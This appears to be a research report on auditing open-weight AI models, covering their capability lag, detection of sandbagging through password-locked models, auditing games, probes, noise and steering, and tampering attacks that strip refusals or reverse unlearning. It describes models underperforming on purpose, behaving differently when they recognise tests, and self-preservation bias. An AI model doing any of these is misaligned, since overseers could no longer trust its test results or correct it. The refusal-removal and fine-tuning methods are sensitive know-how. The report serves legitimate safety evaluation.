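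AISI arrived at this range using two sets of tests. It first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released 4 months before it. AISI then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and tried the models on other simulated networks. In these tests, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost 7 months earlier.

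AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than short tasks. When a model gets stuck in a network, researchers also can't tell whether it lacks the security skill for the next step or can't keep track of such a long job. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open model in the study, did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was 7 months older and not among the leaders even then. So the range of 4 to 7 months describes the best open model, and others may be further behind.

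Other measures produce different results for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag from an index that combines many benchmarks, produced by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
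| CAISI, computer security | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Contamination probably explains some of the variation between such estimates. *how far behind are open models* uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers set thresholds, usually every 5%, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each threshold. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. The average gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to select the data points that were sound enough to include, and overruled it in a few cases where they thought it too cautious.

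Private benchmarks may overstate the gap between open and closed models. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and some of these companies serve the models with subtle faults that can lower their scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the material in one supposedly private benchmark, which could have widened the gap. CAISI avoids much of the hosting problem by running the models itself and checking that it can reproduce known scores.

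Newer estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones still vary. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the general lag at about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. For computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecast that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter controls on chips and distillation. It reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In September the best open model was only three points behind the leader, but the two gaps aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests.

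These figures all measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, but a defender would rather know how long open models will take to reach the level of today's closed ones. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, but warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A partial answer came in August, with GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On that benchmark, an open model caught up in about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and used the result to argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards were dangerous, but it had no obvious reason to understate its own model's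 lead.

The gap is larger for people with ordinary hardware. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, but it compared models running on large hosted services. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that on Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6 points, 10 below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 40, 23 below the top. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration with at least 64 processors for running it.

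### Why a score is only a lower bound

A fair test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task without having seen the answer can do that task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different scaffold or a larger budget.

A model's score can depend heavily on the budget it is given. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* reports that on a 32-step simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps in AISI's standard runs and 15.6 when AISI let the runs continue for longer. Its best run reached step 22. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by the length of task, in hours of expert work, that they complete half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens each, though some of that increase may have come from the second try rather than the extra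 tokens.

An auditor can check whether the token budget is limiting a model's score by plotting the model's progress against the tokens it has used. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the score mostly reflects the budget. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so more tokens alone might not have taken it much further. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be less sensitive to the budget than the scores are. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

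A model's measured performance also depends on its scaffold. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, scaffolds and budgets. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. AISI still said a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

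Even two official results for one model can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. A gap of two or three points between different reports is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability.

Scores also go out of date, even though the file doesn't change, because better scaffolds appear and developers learn to get more out of the same base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that every gain came from later training. On Anthropic's internal hacking benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, while GLM-5.2 had solved none of the tasks. GLM-5.2's July score was accurate for that release but a poor guide to what further training could achieve two months later.

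An auditor should publish each score with the exact model file, quantization, prompts, scaffold, token limit, number of attempts and date. The auditor should warn separately about contamination, which makes a score too high. A model that passes a test by recalling a fix from memory may not be able to repair a program it has never seen. A score can also be too low, and allowing more tokens or attempts won't correct it if the model is deliberately doing badly.

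## Telling inability from withheld ability

A low score on a capability test has three possible explanations. The model may lack the skill. It may have the skill but need a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget to show it. Or it may be sandbagging, performing below its real ability either as its own strategy or because somebody trained it to. If a model solves 20% of a set of hacking challenges, an auditor can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

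Sandbagging can start by accident. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it, or train a model not to refuse openly and end up with one that gives poor answers instead. A model could also underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But a report by the UK AI Security Institute, summarised in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, with no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. Most low scores probably aren't caused by sandbagging, so a detection method that often gives false positives isn't much use.

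### Password-locked models

To test detection methods, researchers need models that are certainly hiding an ability. The standard choice is a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes the training. For each problem x, the researchers collect one answer from a weak model and one from a strong model, and fine-tune on both:

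- x → weak answer
- password + x + password → strong answer

The researchers can then confirm with the password that the ability is still there, while the auditor gets the model without the password.

### The auditing games

The most thorough test of detection methods so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research organisations FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people made five models and chose five tests: reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

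A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points and the gain was significant under McNemar's test with 100 questions. McNemar's test uses only the questions that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. If the password turns 15 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones, the p-value is about 0.04 and the model qualifies. If those numbers are 25 and 15, the gain is still 10 points, but the p-value is about 0.15 and the model does not qualify.

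The blue team had the models' weights and could change any part of the input. It could also compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 solved examples per test. It was not allowed to work out which public model each target came from.

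The last two columns show the probability that the blue team gave to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Made from | What the red team did | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B | Made it sandbag on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B | Made it sandbag on hacking challenges, and gave it Baobab's habits | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Honest, but overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | 92% | 92% |
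| Maple | Mistral Large | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B | Honest, but padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to rate the sandbaggers at least 90% likely to be sandbagging and the honest models at most 50% likely, which probably encouraged it to exaggerate. It classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct.

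In the first phase, the blue team suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It correctly suspected one sandbagging model, Oak, but this was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's performance on reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging.

Yew has 73 billion parameters but performs like a model with 8 billion, because it is Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that pass their input through unchanged. This gap made the blue team suspicious of Yew, even though the team was using the same model, without the padding, as its example of honesty. A lineage test would probably have revealed the connection, but the rules didn't allow one. A real auditor of an open-weight model should run a lineage test first.

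### Why transcripts and prompts misled the blue team

The red team had trained Cedar to answer as a weaker model would, so its mistakes looked like genuine inability. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar counted five trombones as one instrument, just as the weaker model did. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

In an earlier practice game, the blue team had caught a different sandbagger by reading its code. The red team had trained that model on deliberate errors, and it made mistakes such as rounding to one decimal place when the task required two. Reading transcripts can therefore work if the model is careless. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a study in which leading models sandbagged without being caught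 16 to 36% of the time, even though a monitor was reading their reasoning.

AI tools for reading transcripts added to the false alarms. One agent, told to look for evidence of sandbagging, argued that Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to 50%. In the practice game, another tool flagged an unmodified, honest model 73 times, more than it flagged any other model. An agent told to find signs of sandbagging will usually find some, so the auditor should also run it on honest models to see how much it finds.

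The blue team relied even more on prompting. It tried 16 system prompts, including psalms and instructions to do badly, on the theory that only a sandbagger would improve after reading a psalm. But honest models improved too, and Cedar gained less than Yew. After the game, the researchers found no significant difference between the gains on tests where models were sandbagging and the gains on tests where they weren't. Trying to get the models to incriminate themselves in conversation didn't help either.

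Prompting became informative when Taylor and colleagues compared each sandbagger with the original model it came from, since the sandbagger generally gained more from the prompts. They think auditors usually can't make this comparison. But someone auditing an open-weight derivative often can, because the original model is often public.

### Looking for deception in the activations

The blue team also trained probes on the models' activations to tell honest from dishonest characters, using true and false statements each model made while playing one or the other. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar had the password. The probe results were arguably the best evidence in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to use them.

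The blue team had some reason to doubt the probe. Baobab's double negatives set it off. Maple also scored high, but only because the blue team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. The probe didn't work at all on Oak. The blue team found this out by telling Oak to sandbag and seeing that the deception score didn't rise, a simple check that any auditor can copy.

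Probes trained specifically on sandbagging did about as well when the researchers tried them after the game. Sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and refusal in Cedar and Oak. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B was also about refusing unethical requests, so an auditor might have accused that model of sandbagging too.

### Training on one solved example

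A model that already has a skill may need very little training to start using it, but a model that doesn't know chemistry can't learn it from the answer to one question. For each test, the blue team took one transcript of Claude solving a problem that the target had struggled with, trained the target on that transcript repeatedly, and kept the version of the target that improved most.

Cedar scored 31% on the hacking challenges without the password and 58% with it. On the reasoning puzzles, it scored 75% without the password and 90% with it. After training on a single example from a test, Cedar always scored higher on that test than it had with the password. The blue team saw large gains on several tests and correctly changed its mind about Cedar.

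The auditor missed Oak because it didn't have time to train any model on a solved hacking challenge. When the researchers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Training on one science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task, hardly improved at hacking after training on other subjects. The auditor therefore needs a solved example of every kind of task that matters.

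Training the models to comply with harmful requests made them stop refusing but didn't raise the sandbaggers' scores. Some earlier studies had raised sandbaggers' scores this way, often using requests much closer to the test questions.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on solved examples to remove any sandbagging before they measure a dangerous ability, without first trying to prove that the model is sandbagging. The advice also suits auditors of open-weight models, who can do this training without the developer's permission. But some tasks, such as open-ended research, have no reference solutions to train on. An auditor could reward good attempts instead, but that fails if the model never makes one. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from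 the same original model.

### A hidden skill or a new one?

Honest models improved too. One example raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the reference model's score on some of the reasoning puzzles by the same amount. At tic-tac-toe, many models went from a poor score to nearly 100% because they had learned something new from the example. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the example's moves.

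To separate the two explanations, the auditor can give the same training to a control model that is known to lack the skill, and calculate

excess gain = (target after − target before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose training raises the target's score from 30% to 62% and the control's from 28% to 39%. The control's 11-point gain is roughly what a model can learn from the training itself, including the right format for its answers. The target's excess gain is 32 − 11 = 21 points, which probably comes from ability it already had.

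The control should be about as large as the target and start from a similar score, because a larger model may learn more from the same example. In the games, the reference model served as a rough control. It gained 10 points, which showed that Baobab's gain was weak evidence of sandbagging. However, the reference model had 8 billion parameters, so it wasn't a close match for the larger models. It is also hard to be sure that a control lacks a skill rather than just failing to show it. A simple extra precaution is to choose test questions that the training example wouldn't help a model answer, which would have excluded the tic-tac-toe result.

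A large gain from training is good evidence that a model could do more than it showed, but it doesn't measure how much ability the model was deliberately withholding. Oak, for example, scored 28% on the hacking challenges normally, 41% with the password, and about 63% after training. The password accounts for only 13 of the 35 points gained. The original Llama 3.3 70B scored 56%, so some of the remaining gain may come from training restoring ability that the red team damaged when it made Oak.

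Even a perfect control can't distinguish sandbagging from poor elicitation, since in both cases the model already had the skill. The distinction hardly matters for estimating what the model can do, but an auditor who wants to accuse a developer of hiding an ability needs other evidence, such as a trigger that switches the ability on.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise requires no solved examples to train on, only test questions that the auditor can mark. The idea is that whatever makes a model underperform may be more fragile than the ability itself. The auditor adds a small random number to each weight and repeats the test:

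w′ = w + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

An honest model's score should usually fall as the noise level σ increases, while a sandbagging model's score may rise for a while. The usual measure is the improvement ratio ξ, the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. A model that scores 40% without noise and at best 50% with it has a ratio of 1.25.

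*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that five rounds of noise were enough to improve models that researchers had prompted, password-locked or given an incentive to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the games and got much weaker results. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios overlapped too much to classify a model reliably. Models that had only been told to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2.

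Taking the best of several scores also inflates the ratio. Suppose a model averages 50% with or without noise, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five runs will average about 56%, which gives a ratio of 1.12. The auditor should therefore choose the noise level on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another.

### Does the model recognise a test?

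A model that underperforms only during tests has to recognise them. Auditors can use a probe to look for this evaluation awareness in an open-weight model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They used it to separate test questions from real users' messages in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model (0.5 is chance).

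The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the prompts with the strongest internal signal weren't noticeably the ones on which models mentioned a test. An auditor who only searches transcripts for such remarks could therefore miss most of the awareness. However, benchmark questions and real messages differ in style, and the probe used to measure the internal signal may partly detect that difference.

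How evaluation awareness changes with model size is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by ten multiplies its awareness by the same factor each time. But the study left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no such law. Within Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the awareness signal rose and fell as size increased or was weaker in larger models. It also peaked in earlier layers as models grew.

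*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models recognise tests less by the format of a prompt, such as multiple-choice options, and more by the situation it describes. If that holds generally, rewriting a benchmark question as ordinary conversation will do less to disguise it from a large model than from a small one. Auditors should measure a model's awareness of being tested directly rather than predict it from the model's size.

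Evaluation awareness doesn't come only from safety training. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. They could already separate tests from real messages in the base model, and the separation improved after the first round of fine-tuning, then stayed about the same.

### Steering a model to act as if deployed

An auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently under test can steer its activations towards those of ordinary use and repeat the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model became worse at telling tests from real use and lost a modest amount of accuracy on other tasks. Steering with random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

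Steering can also change safety results. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering reduced refusals on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, from 31.0% to 23.1%, and the share of replies that mentioned a test fell from 14.0% to 11.0%. The model may have been refusing some requests because it suspected a test, or steering may have weakened its refusals directly. Altering selected neurons instead suppressed mentions of tests far more at similar refusal rates, so a fall in refusals isn't a good measure of how much awareness the auditor has removed.

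*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to check whether models were hiding a bias towards keeping themselves running. Suppressing evaluation awareness didn't increase the measured bias in either of two models. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, increasing that awareness reduced the measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. That model apparently gives more acceptable answers when steered to suspect a test, but there was no sign that it did so without steering.

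None of these three experiments tested steering on a model known to be hiding a skill. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering failed to unlock some especially robust password-locked models, but fine-tuning succeeded. Steering is therefore better suited to checking behaviour than to recovering a suspected hidden ability.

According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If this makes test results less informative, monitoring models in real use becomes more important. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before release, warns that monitoring is getting harder. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that make AI systems possible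 to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

A model that often suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result, and it may not be able to tell tests from real work. To judge whether it can, auditors should also check records of real work to see how often it suspects a test there. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of evaluations. If it also does so in 75% of real tasks, the suspicion is only 1.2 times as common in evaluations, and its good behaviour in them will probably carry over to real work. If it does so in 5% of real tasks, the suspicion is 18 times as common in evaluations, and good test results are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real work.

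Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. With an open-weight model, the evaluator could at least have steered the model and compared the results.

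## Estimating what modified copies could do

Attackers can modify an open-weight model before using it. They can remove its refusals, train it further in biology or hacking, and connect it to better tools. Even a complete test of the official release therefore doesn't measure what a modified copy could do. Auditors can make and test modified copies too, but they have time for only a few of the many possible ones.

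### Capability within a budget

A model has no fixed worst case, because somebody with unlimited money could keep training it until it could do almost anything. The auditor therefore has to ask what an attacker with a particular budget could get out of it. Let M be the published model, m a modification, and S the score of the modified model on a test of some dangerous skill. The model's capability within a budget B is

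C(B) = the highest S(m(M)) over all modifications m that cost B or less

Modifications here include changes to the tools, the scaffold and the number of attempts as well as to the weights. An auditor who tries n of them within the budget learns only

L = the highest of S(m₁(M)), S(m₂(M)), …, S(mₙ(M))

The attacker could make any of the same modifications, so L can't be higher than C(B), but it can be much lower. Suppose a model scores 20% as released, 38% without its refusals and 45% after further training. The auditor knows that an attacker can reach 45%, but a method that nobody tried might reach 70%. A 4-point margin of error on the 45% would cover only chance variation from the choice of test questions. Picking the best of several noisy scores can also make the estimate of L too high, so the auditor should retest the best-scoring copy on new questions.

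David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made the same point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, saying that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The quotation comes from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on how developers should describe the attackers they worry about.

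C(B) also rises after release, even with the same file and budget, because processors get cheaper, researchers publish better training methods and scaffolds, and newer models can write training examples or do the engineering for an attacker who lacks the skill. Once someone uploads an abliterated copy, others can also download a model without refusals instead of paying to make one.

The budget should include the cost of running the model. The 64 processors in Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 would cost $256 an hour at $4 an hour each. Tom's Hardware notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors to run Kimi K3. An attacker with $500 might be able to afford a small modification to such a model but no more than a few hours of running it afterward.

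### Describing the attacker

Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A lone biology student with $1,000 and a state laboratory with $10 million would make different modifications and need different kinds of help from the model.

Zhang wants developers to write down these assumptions before they test, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer who dislikes a result can decide afterwards that the attacker in the test was unrealistically well funded. Written assumptions also make a reassuring result easier to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive tests couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of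 mass destruction. A test of the same model that assumed a novice attacker could have produced a reassuring result.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to estimate C(B) before a release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes malicious fine-tuning, in which the company trained its own copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on the dangerous subject and at least $1 million worth of processor time. This attacker could train gpt-oss substantially further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

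The researchers first rewarded a copy for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then trained copies in two fields:

- For biology, they combined public and internal datasets and trained the model to use a web browser. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, put mistakes into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.
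- For computer security, they trained the model on 264 hacking challenges and let it use a terminal and a browser. To stop it from looking up solutions, they had o3 list websites with published answers, and blocked them.

They compared the results with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at the "High" level could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

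The official release's score can badly understate what a modified copy can do. One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after the malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts. It still scored below experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols.

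The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, collaborated with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

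Training for computer security raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and without hints neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks. Repeated attempts helped, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws might accept that many failures, but one attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm.

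OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the weights.

### How much the gpt-oss test established

OpenAI deserves credit for testing the copies an attacker would make, but L may still have been well below C(B). Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. For example, it included no real cases of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were also simple, and they didn't try adding back the dangerous biology documents OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

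The security result is probably the most outdated. Most of the failures the researchers saw had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Better scaffolds and general training can reduce these mistakes, and developers have improved both a great deal since August 2025.

The comparison with other open models was also flawed, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not its rivals. OpenAI therefore underestimated what attackers could already do with those rivals and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. Correcting the comparison would have supported the release, but it would also have shown that the existing danger was greater than estimated.

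The review was only partly independent. SecureBio contributed tests and several outside groups gave feedback, but OpenAI, which had a product to release, chose which attacker to simulate, did the training and made the decision.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. This suggests that auditors with less money could run a cheap test and may still find much of what an expensive one would. That may not hold for a model with less training than gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and had less left to gain from further training.

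### Removing refusals for under $500

An independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, assumed an attacker with much less money. With less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, the evaluators cut the model's refusal rate from 100% to 5% while preserving its capability. The remaining refusals are hardly an obstacle, because a user can rephrase the request and try again.

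OpenAI tried to find out how capable a rich attacker could make a model, while the Kimi K2.5 result is about the price of using the capability a model already has. If that price is $500, an auditor should treat the refusals as absent when estimating what a determined person could do. The UK AI Security Institute notes that even safeguards that are trivial to disable still help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. However, an unsophisticated person can also download a copy that somebody else has modified.

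CAISI, by contrast, tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusal training in place. How much this matters depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious security requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 practical exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose, so removing its refusals would probably have changed its score on those tasks very little.

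The choice leaves a larger gap in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. The results therefore don't show how useful an abliterated copy would be to someone making a weapon. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

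### Few developers test modified copies

OpenAI's test remains unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes four approaches, together called proportional evaluation, and assesses whether 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 met them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

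The researchers published this standard in May 2026, after all 37 families had come out, so the developers had not agreed to follow it. But the result fits Casper and colleagues' earlier finding that only one of ten popular families, gpt-oss, came with documented tampering tests. Developers also rarely try to prevent tampering. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma models or xAI's Grok 1.

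Outside auditors can fill some of the gap, but fine-tuning costs far more than sending prompts. Casper and colleagues consider the computing cost a particular obstacle to tampering tests on thousands of models. If a modest set of tests cost $500 per model, testing 10,000 derivatives would cost $5 million. Testing only the popular parent models and a sample of their derivatives would cost much less.

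An auditor agent can reduce human work by choosing the settings, starting the training runs and checking the results. An auditor who runs every attack once with the default settings may mistake a badly tuned attack for a good defence. If the learning rate is too low, fine-tuning barely changes the model and its safeguards look strong. If it is too high, the model produces nonsense and looks harmless. *TamperBench* (2026), a free testing framework, therefore searches for good settings for each combination of attack and model. Its developers used it on 21 open-weight models.

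### What one attack reveals about others

If different attacks succeed on the same models, an auditor can learn a lot by running only a few of the attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 models made from Llama 3 8B. Each had been through unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge, in this case of potentially dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations.

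They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. They also scored each unlearning method by how much knowledge it removed without damaging the rest of the model:

U = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − 0.25)

W and W′ are the WMDP-Bio scores before and after unlearning, and G and G′ are the corresponding scores for general ability. A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting, the best of the eight methods, lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so it scored 0.43/0.45, or 0.96.

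| Model | WMDP-Bio score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

An auditor who tried only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all the knowledge. Fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps brought most of it back. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper attack resistance withstood fine-tuning much better, but it had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* mentions the common criticism that such methods tend either to weaken useful abilities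 or to fail against a determined attacker.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers also tried a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, an attack that the team members defending the models hadn't seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test is therefore a reasonable, though imperfect, way to allow for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues compare it to designing a building to withstand several times the expected load.

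In a statistical analysis, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. An auditor could probably skip some of the attacks that behave alike. But fine-tuning attacks that used harmful data differed considerably from one another, so an auditor should try several of those.

The comparison with prompts indicates that fine-tuning usually finds at least as much as prompting. This offers limited reassurance about an open-weight model, because an attacker with the weights can fine-tune it too, and may do it better than the auditor. The experiment did not establish an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve this way. It also used a single parent model with 8 billion parameters and attacks that required few resources. When the researchers repeated the experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to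 do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether success with one kind of attack predicted success with the other.

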